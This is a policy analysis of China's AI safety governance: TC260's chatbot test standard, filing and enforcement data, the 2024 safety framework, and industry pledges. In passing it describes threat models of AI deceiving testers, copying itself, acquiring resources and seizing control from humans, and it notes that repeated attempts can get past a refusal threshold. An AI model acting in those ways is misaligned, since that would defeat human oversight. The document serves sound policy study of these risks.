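The thresholds stayed the same, but their place in the document changed. The draft, translated in CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2024), moved the pass rates for training data, answers and refusals all to an appendix "for reference". The final text, in CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), returned the 90 percent minimum for clean answers to the main requirements but left the refusal rates and the 96 and 98 percent minimums for training data in the appendix.

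Most of the additions make the test more thorough. The question banks must now cover every language the service supports and every type of output, including images, audio and video. The human check of 4,000 training items applies to each type of data separately. Developers must regularly check for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. Models that run on a phone or other device must now have keyword filters and safety logs on the device itself.

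The standard also has a long appendix on how to verify each requirement, listing the evidence to examine, the expected result and the condition for passing. To check a company's handling of copyright, for example, assessors read its policies, put test questions to the service and interview the person in charge. This makes the test easier for outsiders to run, and the standard now includes third-party evaluation institutions among its intended users.

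Three requirements in the 2024 document were later dropped. The first obliged any provider that built on another company's foundation model to use one with a filing. The second asked developers to assess whether their supply of chips and software was secure. The third told them to pay attention to long-term risks, to be cautious about AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and to focus on the danger that someone might use AI to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons. TC260 had never set a test for these risks, and the May 2024 draft already omitted the clause on them. The committee returned to them four months later in the framework, which sets no pass rates.

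CSET's translators doubt that regulators can enforce the stricter parts of the standard, given the "cutthroat competition" and rapid release of new models in China.

### Filings and enforcement

The CAC regularly publishes the number of services that have completed each procedure. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives the totals for the end of 2025 and the growth during that year, so the 2024 figures can be calculated. People's Daily Online's *中国、611種類の生成AIサービスが届出を完了* (2025) gives the count on the day the new standard took effect. ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) gives the latest figures.

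| Date | National filings | Local registrations | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| End of 2024 | 302 | 105 | MLex |
| 1 November 2025 | 611 | – | People's Daily Online |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 | MLex |
| 30 June 2026 | 988 | 598 | Sabio |
| End of August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 | ABC Color |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 | ABC Color |

National filings quadrupled in less than two years, and the new standard does not seem to have slowed them for long. The totals are not a count of models or companies. They include only successful applications, so nobody can tell from them how many applicants fail or give up.

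Early enforcement against services without a filing was modest. According to Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*, regulators in Chongqing summoned the operators of two websites in July 2024 for offering generative AI without an assessment or filing and ordered them to stop. The same legal review finds that penalties nationwide mostly concern content or missing filings. In June 2025, for instance, the Shanghai regulator summoned the company behind Zhumengdao, a role-playing chatbot app, over vulgar content and told it to protect minors better. By that month, platforms under the regulator's guidance had removed more than 2,700 AI agents and penalised over 1,400 accounts.

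TC260 added a guide to emergencies in September 2025. It sorts incidents into four levels. Providers must immediately report the more serious kinds if, for example, they happen five times within 24 hours or affect more than 10,000 users. These incidents include serious violations of socialist core values and large data leaks.

The campaigns then grew much larger. In April 2026 the CAC began a drive whose targets included models without a filing, weak content filters and missing labels. In the first phase, the regulator removed over 14,000 websites, apps and agents and suspended more than 26,000 accounts, according to Global Times' *Chinese internet regulator announces progress in AI rectification campaign*. It also took down nine illegal open-source datasets. It did not say how many of the removed products lacked a filing.

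Police inspections in 2026 give the best evidence of what happens inside companies that have gone through the procedure. Global Times' *Chinese police find AI training data problems at over 60% of firms* reports that the Ministry of Public Security inspected companies with registered models and services and found problems with the sourcing, labelling or use of training data at more than 60 percent of them. At one leading developer, suppliers chose and trained the data labellers without the developer's knowledge, although TC260's test requires labellers to be trained and examined. More than 200 services had not implemented China's basic cybersecurity scheme. Some companies' practices did not match their written policies. Self-assessments consist largely of such written evidence, so these findings are a good reason to doubt the value of the signed reports.

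### Political content or dangerous capability

Critics object that the system tests for the wrong thing. CSET's editors judged that the draft standard focuses mainly on content the Party finds objectionable, which they say includes pornography and hate speech as well as criticism of the Party's monopoly on power. China Media Project examined a set of sample questions that its sellers marketed as a supplement to the standard. A key body in the standard's drafting had helped write the set. In those questions, advocating human rights can count as a threat to state power, and a public artwork can count as terrorism or extremism.

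The same researchers used one English prompt to ask three Chinese chatbots for Uyghur cultural preservation exchange programmes. Zhipu's and DeepSeek's models named none and praised the government's work instead. Alibaba's model recommended some, along with government initiatives. The test is small, but it points to a flaw in the refusal measure. A bland official statement probably does not count as a refusal, so a chatbot could answer every awkward question with one and still meet both refusal thresholds.

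None of the 31 risks is a dangerous capability, such as skill at hacking or designing a pathogen, and companies have published little about such capabilities themselves. The research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and September 2026 and found safety results for only 31, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *研究公司称中国AI开发商只为一小部分模型公布安全测试结果*. No major Chinese developer had published tests of a frontier text model that covered cyberattacks, biology and loss of control, though they may have run such tests privately. But the police found that most operators concentrated their security resources on reducing inappropriate answers, as one would expect of companies that must pass a test of their answers.

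One counterargument is that China has built a system for testing AI before release, and that the state can use it for other dangers. More than 1,200 services have completed the filing process. Their developers have had to write banks of test questions, sample the answers, have senior managers sign the results, and repeat the assessment after important updates. Regulators can order corrections, and app stores must carry out checks. TC260 could add biological weapons to the list of risks by revising a standard, without a new law.

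This reply is persuasive about the institutions but much less so about the test. A 95 percent refusal rate may be adequate for offensive content, where one bad answer does limited harm, but someone who wants instructions for a weapon can keep asking. If each attempt had an independent 5 percent chance of success, at least one of 20 attempts would succeed about 64 percent of the time. Deception and self-replication are harder still to test for, because testers need to watch what a model does over many steps with real tools, which they can't do with a bank of single questions.

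The filing requirement also comes too late for some of these dangers. Companies file when they offer a service to the public, which makes sense if the worry is public opinion. But a model could help its developer's staff attack a computer network, or escape their control, while it is still an internal research project, and the 2023 measures do not require any test at that stage.

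## The AI Safety Governance Framework of September 2024

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) covers dangers that TC260's chatbot test had left out, including help with weapons and AI systems that escape human control. It came out on 9 September 2024 in Guangzhou, at the main forum of China Cybersecurity Week, a nationwide campaign to raise awareness of online dangers. Geopolitechs writes that the CAC orchestrated the release. Gao Lin, who directs the CAC's cybersecurity coordination bureau, called the framework one of the government's "landmark achievements", according to MLex's *Update to China's AI framework* (2024).

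TC260 says in the preface that the framework is meant to carry out the Global AI Governance Initiative and build agreement on AI safety among governments, companies, researchers and individuals. The preface cites no law. According to China Daily (2024), the committee described the framework as "essential technical guidance".

Dehao Zhang notes in *China*, an overview for the legal research service DataGuidance, that the framework is not even a national standard. Other texts often make the framework's duties binding for personal data and online content, but seldom for weapons or loss of control.

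### The sentence on the bottom line

TC260's framework opens with its aims. It calls AI innovation the "first priority" (第一要务), makes risk prevention its "starting point and ultimate goal", and repeats the formula of giving equal weight to development and security.

The "security bottom line" appears in the first of the framework's four principles, "Be inclusive and prudent to ensure safety". In the Chinese text, reproduced in Asia Growth Partners' *AI Safety Governance Framework*, TC260 encourages innovation and promises an inclusive attitude to research and applications. It then calls for strictly holding the security bottom line (严守安全底线) and taking timely measures against risks that endanger national security, the public interest or the public's lawful rights and interests (对危害国家安全、社会公共利益、公众合法权益的风险及时采取措施).

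This is the closest TC260 comes to a definition. The sentence names three interests, and including lawful rights makes the bottom line much wider than Xi's account of bottom-line thinking, which concentrated on risks that could derail the whole country. If a hospital chatbot leaks one patient's records, it infringes that patient's lawful rights, so on a literal reading the leak crosses the bottom line, as does an AI-assisted attack on the power grid. TC260 does not say how serious the harm must be.

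The Chinese sentence has no grammatical subject, so a reader can't tell who must take the measures. The official English version uses "we" as the subject, but TC260 writes standards and has no power to act against a company.

The English version also omits the bottom line, replacing it with "We make every effort to ensure AI safety". This is a weaker promise than holding the line, because it can be kept even if the effort fails. Asia Growth Partners, a consultancy, translates the same words as "security baselines", which an engineer might take to mean a minimum technical configuration. Foreign readers could easily miss that the original phrase is the one Chinese officials use in their speeches.

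The other three principles concern method:

- **Agile governance.** TC260 undertakes to track new risks, adjust its measures and respond to matters that genuinely need government regulation (确需政府监管事项). That wording makes regulation the exception.
- **Technology and management together.** Developers, providers and users each carry responsibility for their own part of the chain, under government oversight, industry self-regulation and public scrutiny.
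- **Openness and cooperation.** China should share good practice with other countries and help to build a global system of AI governance.

### Two classes of risk

TC260 lists 26 risks in two classes of 13 each. Inherent risks come from flaws in the technology itself, and application risks come from its use.

| Class | Group | Risks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inherent | Models and algorithms | Outputs that nobody can explain; bias; weak robustness; theft and tampering; unreliable output; adversarial attacks |
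| Inherent | Data | Unlawful collection and use; harmful content and poisoning; poor annotation; leaks |
| Inherent | Systems | Defects and backdoors; insecure computing infrastructure; supply-chain disruption |
| Application | Cyberspace | Harmful content; deception and bypassed identity checks; leaks through careless use; cyberattacks; flaws that spread when developers reuse a model |
| Application | Real world | Failures in fields such as finance, transport and medicine; crime; misuse of dual-use technologies |
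| Application | Cognition | "Information cocoons"; cognitive warfare |
| Application | Ethics | Discrimination and unequal access to AI; disruption of the social order; future loss of control |

Robustness is a model's ability to keep working when conditions change or someone interferes with it. In an adversarial attack, someone crafts an input that subtly misleads the model. Dual-use technologies have both civilian and military uses. An information cocoon is the narrow range of material people see when algorithms keep showing them what they already like.

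The two classes help identify where a risk begins and who can reduce it. A developer can make a diagnostic model more reliable, while the hospital that uses it can decide how far to trust it. But some risks don't fit neatly into one category. Data poisoning counts as inherent even though it usually requires an attacker, and cyberattacks appear in both the cyberspace and the real-world groups.

Some entries reflect the position of the Chinese state. Under supply chains, TC260 complains that "certain countries", presumably mainly the United States, use export restrictions to cut off chips, software and tools. Harmful content can threaten "ideological security", according to the framework. Its entry on cognitive warfare covers using fake news and social media bots to interfere in other countries' affairs and shape what their people believe.

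TC260 writes that AI may transform traditional views on "employment, fertility, and education" and so disturb the social order. Sheehan and Singer call this reference to labour brief and ambiguous. It is also less explicit than CAICT's 2018 white paper, which mentioned unemployment directly.

### The passage on future loss of control

The last of the 26 risks is that AI could become uncontrollable. TC260 warns of AI "autonomously acquiring external resources, conducting self-replication", becoming self-aware, "seeking for external power, and attempting to seize control from humans". No earlier Chinese state framework contained such a passage, although a clause in TC260's chatbot requirements of February 2024 touched on the subject.

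Both documents mention self-copying, but the framework's passage omits deception and self-modification, which the earlier clause included. Omitting deception matters most, because a system that deceives its testers could hide everything else on the list.

The Chinese wording is more guarded than the official English translation. TC260 writes that it cannot rule out (不排除) these developments, whereas the translation reads "there is a risk". The Chinese grammar also suggests a sequence in which a system gains resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and looks for power, and this creates the danger of a contest with people for control. The English presents these steps as a list.

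Some of these behaviours are easier to test for than others. An evaluator can give a model access to a computer and watch whether it copies its own files to another machine, or obtains computing power without permission. There is no accepted test for self-awareness, but a system wouldn't need to be self-aware to escape control. A program that copies itself because more copies help it finish a task could be just as hard to stop as one that does so to survive.

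TC260 also distinguishes this danger from ordinary failures. It uses the common Chinese term for loss of control (失控) for breakdowns in systems such as self-driving cars or medical software after misuse or an attack. For the future risk, it uses 脱离控制, which is closer to "breaking away from control".

The passage is oddly placed under ethical risks, next to discrimination and changing attitudes to childbearing. A tendency to seek power would be a property of the AI system itself, so it seems to fit better under inherent risks. The placement matters because the countermeasures follow the classes. For ethical risks, TC260 offers only two technical measures, one of which is about preventing discrimination. A table at the end of the framework matches loss of control with the other, which is that AI systems in key sectors should have "high-efficient emergency management and control measures".

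"Key sectors" here means government departments, critical information infrastructure, and fields that directly affect public safety or health. An experimental model in a developer's laboratory would normally fall outside that definition, even if it is the most capable model in the country.

TC260 is clearer in one sentence of the guidelines, where it asks users in key sectors to ensure that AI operates under human authorisation and remains under human control. The 2023 initiative, however, had placed this duty on developers, who are in a much better position to fulfil it.

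In a related guideline, TC260 says developers should create "effective and reliable alignment algorithms" so that risks to values and ethics stay controllable. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend. No developer had a method proven to be reliable in 2024, so TC260 was in effect asking developers to solve an open research problem.

### Countermeasures and a flawed table

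TC260 proposes 21 technical measures, 12 for inherent risks and nine for application risks. The measures on data are the most specific. TC260 says developers should follow the rules on personal information, protect intellectual property, keep material about weapons out of the training data, secure sensitive data, use truthful and varied sources, and obey the rules on data transfers and exports. For AI systems, it asks companies to disclose capabilities and risks, label outputs, protect platforms that host several models, keep services running, and patch flaws in software and hardware.

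The measures for models are much less detailed. The framework addresses bias, weak robustness, theft, unreliable output and adversarial attacks mainly through a single sentence about secure development standards. These are different technical problems. Making a model less biased, for example, requires different data and tests from stopping a competitor from stealing it.

For application risks, TC260 asks companies to stop outsiders from tampering with running models, restrict services to a preset scope, trace their final use and develop tools that detect AI-generated content. It also calls for strict measures against the abuse of AI systems that analyse people's questions to work out their identity, preferences and ways of thinking. Six years earlier, a Chinese state think tank had listed monitoring public opinion among AI's useful applications.

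The closing table is supposed to tell a reader which measures go with which risk, but several of the matches make little sense:

- **Failures in transport or medicine.** The table gives only one technical measure for these, which is to trace the end use of AI in order to prevent the manufacture of weapons of mass destruction. Emergency controls would be a more obvious answer to a faulty self-driving car.
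- **Cyberattacks with AI.** The measure is to protect the model from interference and tampering. That protects the model from hackers, but an intact model can still write malware for them.
- **Unlabelled AI content.** The table again points to protection against tampering, although TC260 has a measure on clear labels elsewhere in the text.

These look like drafting errors. *Facing AI, Employing A Safe Approach* (Ma, 2024), an analysis by the Chinese law firm AnJie Broad, reprinted the table three weeks later without mentioning them. A company that used the table as a checklist would make several mistakes.

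### Ten governance measures

The next part is addressed to government and industry as a whole. TC260 recommends the following:

1. Grade AI systems by function and use, test them according to risk, and register some of them.
2. Make AI services traceable, with digital certificates for public systems and labels on AI output.
3. Clarify the rules on data security and personal information in AI.
4. Develop AI responsibly, with ethics reviews and high-quality datasets.
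5. Secure the supply chain through open-source release and joint work on chips and software.
6. Study how to explain AI decisions and correct errors in them.
7. Share information about threats, and prepare for emergencies with plans and drills.
8. Train specialists in AI safety.
9. Educate the public, encourage self-regulation and set up a channel for complaints.
10. Cooperate abroad, support an AI governance body within the United Nations and study the creation of an "AI safety governance alliance".

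The registration proposal is the closest the framework comes to a capability threshold. It would apply to systems whose computing and reasoning capacities have reached "a certain threshold", and to systems in specific industries. The framework does not specify the threshold or the industries.

Lawyers disagreed about whether it would lead to more or less regulation. DLA Piper, in *China releases AI safety governance framework* (2024), expects less, because only powerful or sensitive systems would need approval, whereas it says every AI system needs approval now. Zhang expects registration to extend from services that can sway public opinion to high-risk fields such as finance, education and healthcare, which would mean more regulation. Zhang describes the existing rules more accurately, since the 2023 measures do not cover research and internal use. But TC260 did not explain whether the new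 registration would replace filing or be added to it, so the text gives little support for either forecast.

The proposal could make up for the late start of filing, because registered systems would need safety protection throughout their life cycle, including design, research and testing.

TC260 is wholly positive about open source. It recommends publishing AI technology under open-source terms to diversify the sources of supply. It warns that flaws in a foundation model, a large general model that others adapt, will pass to the products built on it, but it does not mention that anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train away its safeguards.

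Zhang doubts some of the other recommendations. Separate rules on data in AI would be unusual by international standards, and Zhang would prefer guidance on how China's existing data laws apply. On emergencies, Zhang notes that companies already have to report cybersecurity and data incidents, but asks whether those duties cover AI incidents. A model could act against its operator's instructions without leaking data or involving an intruder. If the existing duties do not cover such a case, Zhang argues, China needs a new notification system with a legal basis.

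The recommendation on labels was followed up fastest. AI Safety in China reports that five days after the framework's release, the CAC published draft rules on visible and hidden labels for AI-generated content, which also gave online platforms a role in warning users about synthetic material. The CAC must have begun drafting those rules before the framework came out. SESEC reports that TC260 had started on a plan for AI safety standards by June 2024, and that four individual standards were already out for comment, including one on labels.

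TC260 and the CAC had started some of this standards work before the framework was published, and the framework gave it a common structure. This complicates Sheehan and Singer's argument, based partly on the labelling rules, that the framework drives Chinese standards. A standard on a subject that nobody had begun to work on by September 2024 would be a better test of the framework's influence.

### Guidelines for four groups

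The framework ends with 35 guidelines: ten for developers, ten for service providers, nine for users in key sectors and six for the general public.

Under the framework, developers should hold ethics reviews, protect their data and training environment, check for bias, and keep earlier versions of commercial products so they can revert to them. They should also test their models regularly and write detailed reports.

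Service providers should publish what their products can and cannot do, and explain the limits in contracts that users can understand. They should monitor risks in real time and report incidents to the "competent authorities", which TC260 does not name. If a service relies on other companies' models, the provider should check the developers' statements of responsibility so that it can trace faults back through the supply chain. Contracts should give providers the right to end a service when a customer misuses it.

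The guidelines for key sectors are the most practical. They advise users to audit their AI systems, limit the data those systems can reach, and avoid leaving decisions entirely to AI. Users should also record cases in which staff overrule the AI, look for the reasons, and be able to switch quickly to people or older methods after an accident. A hospital that followed this advice would know how often its doctors reject the software's diagnosis and could keep treating patients if the software failed.

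TC260 advises the public to choose reputable products, read the terms of service, avoid entering sensitive information unnecessarily, and prevent children from becoming addicted.

### From a weapons risk to a developer's duty

For a company training a model to help chemists design medicines, the main danger is the misuse of dual-use technologies, which TC260 classes as a real-world application risk. TC260 warns that AI could greatly reduce the ability non-experts need to "design, synthesize, acquire, and use" nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The warning applies to this company because its model may also be able to propose new poisons.

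The company's first task is to keep "sensitive data in high-risk fields" out of its training data. DLA Piper describes this as a ban, but the official English version uses "should", and TC260 published no list of what counts as sensitive. The company needs data about toxic substances to predict which medicines would harm patients. Removing a lot of this data would make its product worse, but it could remove very little and describe the rest as medical research. The filing test does not cover weapons, so it would not settle how much the company should remove.

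The company might miss this task because the closing table lists the exclusion of weapons data under data poisoning and data leaks, but not under the misuse of dual-use technologies.

The table lists limits on the service to counter that misuse. The company should remove functions that people might abuse, keep the model within its intended scope and trace its end use. It can do much of this if it runs the model on its own servers, where it can check customers' identities and keep logs. If it publishes the model's weights, as TC260's advice on supply chains encourages, it can no longer trace their use or restrict what people do with them.

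The company might also belong in the proposed register of powerful systems, but in September 2024 it could not tell, because TC260 had not set the threshold.

The guidelines for developers end with a duty to test. TC260 tells developers to define the aims and scope of their tests, build varied test data, combine manual and automated methods, and use sandboxes, which are isolated environments where a model can do no outside harm. It does not name a test for chemical weapons, set a pass mark or say who should receive the report. If a model designed a working nerve agent in the sandbox, the company would meet the guideline on reports by analysing the problem and proposing an improvement, and none of the ten developer guidelines calls for delaying the release.

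Other rules give developers more help against data poisoning. TC260 wants training data to come from clear and lawful sources, and its content to be better sampled and tested. The filing test also limits how much unlawful content a source may contain. But its reviewers look for offensive material, and a skilful attacker will plant documents that look harmless.

### Reception and gaps

TC260 identified the areas where AI might cause harm but did not rank the risks by severity, so a company with a small safety budget can't tell from the framework whether to spend it on reducing hallucinations or on preventing the misuse of AI for biological weapons. DLA Piper contrasts the framework with the EU's AI Act, which sorts AI systems into four levels of risk and sets requirements for each. Zhang likewise considers the European approach more mature.

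AI Safety in China, a newsletter published by the safety group Concordia AI, welcomed the framework's substantial treatment of frontier risks such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but found that few of its technical measures address them. This criticism is fair on loss of control, where the only provision is one sentence on emergency measures, but a little harsh on weapons, since TC260 does ask for filtered data, restricted functions and checks on end use. The newsletter also approved of the proposals on explainability research, incident tracking and international standards.

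The best defence of the framework is that TC260 never meant it to be a finished rulebook. SESEC calls it a broad "toolbox" that other countries and organisations could adapt, and expects new Chinese standards largely to follow its basic elements. Geopolitechs similarly sees its main value as a basis for more detailed rules. TC260 wrote that the measures would need continual updating as the technology changed. A fixed score for dangerous capabilities set in 2024 could well have been out of date within a year.

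This defence explains the lack of thresholds and pass marks. It also partly explains the lack of penalties, since a technical document can't impose fines and the CAC would have needed a binding measure to do so. But it doesn't explain why TC260 named no office to receive test reports, or why it didn't tell developers to hold back a model that fails the developer's own tests, because neither step required new science.

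Chinese companies could also read the framework as permission to grow. Ma advises them to respect the red lines in existing law, set up internal reviews and risk tracking, and train their staff. Citing a white paper that Alibaba helped write, Ma also refers to a consensus that a lack of development is the greatest insecurity. TC260 did not say this, but a reader could easily infer it from the phrase "first priority".

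DLA Piper told clients that the framework encourages them to screen out information at odds with socialist ideology. Existing regulations require public-facing services to do this, but the official English version of the framework never mentions socialism or socialist values, which come first in TC260's chatbot test. The committee apparently wrote the framework partly for foreign readers.

It still chose a domestic awareness campaign for the launch. At the United Nations two weeks later, Foreign Minister Wang Yi announced a plan to help developing countries build AI capacity. This fits Sheehan and Singer's view that the framework is mainly for people inside China.

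Zhang expects Chinese legislators to consider the framework when they draft an AI law. Zhang is more relaxed about the dangers themselves, writing that some of them "may be very far from us at this stage", and says the current focus is on data protection, the health of online content and the quality of AI products.

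## Leaders' statements, company pledges and a safety network, July 2024 to August 2025

The Communist Party's leadership called for an oversight system for AI safety seven weeks before TC260 published the framework in September 2024. Over the next year Xi Jinping asked for warning and emergency systems for AI, most of China's leading developers signed a safety pledge, and a group of research institutions formed a counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain and the United States.

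### The Third Plenum decision

The Party's Central Committee adopted a decision on reform on 18 July 2024, at a meeting called the Third Plenum, and published it three days later, according to NPC Observer's *The NPC and the 2024 Third Plenum Decision* (2024). Third plenums usually deal with the economy. This one produced some 300 reform measures to complete by 2029, according to ChinaTalk's *Tech Policy at the Third Plenum*, and the oversight system was one of them.

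Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) note in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* that the Central Committee did not specify which risks the system should cover, though it grouped the measure with public safety problems such as pandemics and cybersecurity. The official explainer mentioned jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations. A senior official in Jiangsu province went further in the *People's Daily* and called for research on "frontier safety technology" and on keeping general-purpose large models controllable.

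China Media Project's *Responding to AI Risks* (2024) took the decision as a sign that AI safety had moved rapidly up the Party's agenda, although commentators found few specifics in the document as a whole. AI safety was only one of its 300 measures, but officials can cite a Central Committee decision for years. That December, an essay from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank close to the security authorities, cited the decision. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), the essay predicted that AI safety would be a key area of work for five years because the decision included it. The essay covered the misuse of AI for weapons and treated developing AI more slowly than other countries as a national security risk, but it did not discuss loss of control.

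### Emergency plans and the Politburo session of April 2025

On 25 February 2025 the government released a new national emergency response plan, replacing one from 2005. The plan lists AI safety among the risks officials should monitor, along with animal epidemics, cybersecurity and financial anomalies. Three days later, at a Politburo study session on public security, Xi grouped AI with disasters, industrial accidents and unsafe food and drugs, and called for prevention.

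Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang had already used stronger language at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January, where he called unchecked international competition in AI a "gray rhino", the term Xi had used in 2019 for obvious dangers that people ignore. Concordia AI points out that top officials rarely apply this label to a specific risk, and that its earlier uses in finance coincided with government action. Ding also compared safety to the brakes on a car, since a driver who can't rely on the brakes can't accelerate with confidence. On this view, safety partly serves faster development, which helps explain how Chinese leaders could ask for more of both.

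The startup DeepSeek gave China's leaders a reason to go faster when it released its R1 reasoning model in January 2025. Within weeks, the company's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, met Premier Li Qiang and then Xi Jinping. When the Politburo studied AI on 25 April, most of Xi's remarks were about catching up and spreading the technology. According to the state media report translated by CSET, he wanted breakthroughs in high-end chips and basic software, more computing power, shared data and AI education at every stage of schooling. He told officials to support the industry through tax, government procurement and intellectual property policy.

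One of the six paragraphs on Xi's speech deals with risk. He said AI brings "unprecedented risks and challenges" as well as opportunities. He asked officials to speed up work on laws, policies, rules for applications and ethical standards, and to build systems for monitoring the technology, warning of risks and responding to emergencies.

In 2018 he had asked officials to study and prevent potential risks, without naming any such systems. This time he asked for things an agency could build. If a model began copying itself between servers, for example, monitoring would have to detect it, a warning would have to reach someone with authority, and an emergency plan would have to specify who could shut the servers down. But in the published account he assigns none of this work to an agency and sets no deadline. The NDRC publicly undertook to build these systems more than a year later.

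Legislation was slow too. In March 2025 the legislature's Standing Committee had promised only to "strengthen legislative research" on AI.

Xi again used "controllable" in both senses, calling for an "autonomously controllable" (自主可控) base of chips and software and for AI that is safe, reliable and controllable.

Singer and colleagues see the session as a sign that regulation may follow, and suggest that the experts behind China's new safety network may be influencing the leadership. The evidence for that influence is circumstantial, and the strongest concerns Zheng Nanning, the Xi'an Jiaotong University professor who lectured to the Politburo that day. Three months later he warned a conference in Shanghai that AI in charge of its own training could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control". Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) notes that Zheng had not previously spoken in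 public about frontier AI safety. It is not publicly known whether he gave the Politburo the same warning. Xi's reported remarks do not require the spread of AI to wait until the warning systems are ready.

### The companies' pledge of December 2024

On 24 December 2024, 17 Chinese companies endorsed the AI Safety Commitments (人工智能安全承诺), organised by the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA). The AIIA is an industry body that works closely with CAICT, the think tank under the industry ministry (MIIT). The pledge therefore came from that ministry's side of the government, whereas the CAC had guided the framework.

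The list of signatories in the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) includes Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Huawei and Volcano Engine, a subsidiary of ByteDance. DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI also signed, as did China Mobile and an AI subsidiary of China Telecom. Moonshot, another leading developer, is not on the list.

The companies made six commitments, which cover safety teams and risk management, testing, data, infrastructure, transparency and research. They promised that expert red teams, which attack a model to find its weaknesses, would test each model before every release or update. Tests of large models would prioritize understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and performance in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law. These priorities do not include weapons or cyberattacks, and the companies did not promise to hold back a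 model that fails.

The companies promised to publish their safety measures and to tell users about a model's capabilities, areas of use, limits and possible risks. They did not promise to publish test results, so a user could learn from the service agreement that a chatbot sometimes invents facts, but not how often it did so in the company's tests.

Each company also pledged to set its own "realistic safety risk baselines". The Chinese term is 基线, an engineering word for a minimum standard, rather than 底线, the word used in official speeches. A company can set its baseline low, and the pledge does not specify what should happen when a model falls below it.

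This is the main difference from the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) describes the Seoul commitments as fundamentally about red lines. A company decides in advance which risks are unacceptable and what it will do if a model reaches them. Singer suggests that Beijing found red lines too restrictive while it was trying to reassure an industry that remembered the crackdown of the COVID years. Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign at Seoul, and 01.AI and MiniMax signed in February 2025.

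The two pledges are otherwise similar, and some of the wording is identical. Singer concludes that the Chinese pledge probably drew directly on the Seoul one and gave imported ideas a domestic origin, which makes them easier to defend in Chinese politics. The Chinese companies promised more on data and infrastructure. They also promised "appropriate safety measures" when they release open-source models, which TC260's framework had described only in positive terms. Neither the companies nor the AIIA explained which measures would be appropriate.

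China Media Project disputes the idea that Chinese and Western companies now agree on safety. Ten of the 17 signatories had input into the national standard for generative AI, whose list of risks begins with violations of socialist core values, so they probably understand "safety" in the pledge as the standard does. This suspicion is reasonable for red-teaming, because a company could present the question banks it needs for filing as its red-team test. It fits the sixth commitment less well, because the companies promised there to study "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents and in embodied AI (robots and other machines with a physical body), which the filing test does not cover.

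The pledge is voluntary, but the AIIA has a record of anticipating regulation. In 2019 and 2020 its working groups, led by CAICT officials, drafted recommendations and an industry pledge that, according to Singer, formed the basis for the rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

### What the signatories have shown

CAICT quickly followed up on the pledge by asking the companies to report, by 15 March 2025, how they had organised their safety teams and which datasets they used for safety tests. It also encouraged them to share their methods for evaluating risk and referred them to the safety frameworks of OpenAI and Anthropic.

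The results went online in July 2025. By then Honor, Vivo, ZTE, Sangfor and Qi An-Xin had joined, making 22 signatories. According to CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), 18 companies disclosed 43 typical practices, on subjects such as team structure, risk baselines, red-teaming methods and emergency response. So at least four signatories disclosed nothing in that round. Concordia AI found the entries brief and "relatively generic", with little detail on what any individual company does.

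Nobody outside the companies appears to have checked the disclosures. In January 2026 CAICT still described verifying them as something the industry could do in future. It also called the available methods for identifying and testing AI risks seriously inadequate. CAICT said that in large companies AI safety usually belongs to one department, which struggles to coordinate the others. This is a candid admission from the pledge's organiser, since the first commitment was to set up teams able to manage risk throughout a model's life.

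The examples in the same report suggest that Chinese companies have done most on compliance. CAICT illustrates red lines and bottom lines with Alibaba's compliance requirements for personal information, content, model safety and intellectual property, but it uses OpenAI as its example for frontier risks and how much of them a company should accept.

Some companies may do more safety testing than they publish. The South China Morning Post's *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for ‘frontier risks’, source says* (2025) cites an anonymous person familiar with the matter, who said DeepSeek had tested its models internally for frontier risks. A single source is weak evidence, but the report is plausible and fits SemiAnalysis's later finding that Chinese developers seldom publish safety results. A company can keep its promise to test without giving outsiders a way to confirm it.

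### A network instead of an institute

Britain and the United States announced the first government AI safety institutes in November 2023, at the Bletchley Park summit in England. Some Chinese scientists wanted a Chinese counterpart, and the Third Plenum decision raised expectations that one was coming. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai set up rival candidates for the role. China was not among the ten founding members of an international network of institutes, which met in San Francisco in November 2024.

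The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) made its debut at a side event of the Paris AI summit in February 2025. DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025) lists eight members:

- **Universities:** Tsinghua University and Peking University.
- **Research institutes and laboratories:** the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences.
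- **Think tanks under MIIT:** CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID).

Its Chinese name (中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络) means "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". The English name puts safety before development and uses "association" instead of "network". Singer and colleagues suggest that the different word order may reflect the priorities of the two audiences.

CnAISDA is more accurately described as a network than an institute. Britain's institute started with £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff, and it tests models for dangerous abilities such as helping a novice carry out a cyberattack. When Singer and colleagues studied CnAISDA in mid-2025, it seemed to have no staff or budget of its own. Its website was only in English and its address and telephone number were Tsinghua's. It did not test models, although CAICT, BAAI and the Shanghai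 AI Laboratory each tested them separately.

This arrangement spared the government from choosing between rival institutions. It also let China join discussions among safety institutes without putting new requirements on Chinese developers. But no one in the network has the job of testing new models before release or the power to demand access to them. The oversight system that the Central Committee asked for in 2024 would presumably need both.

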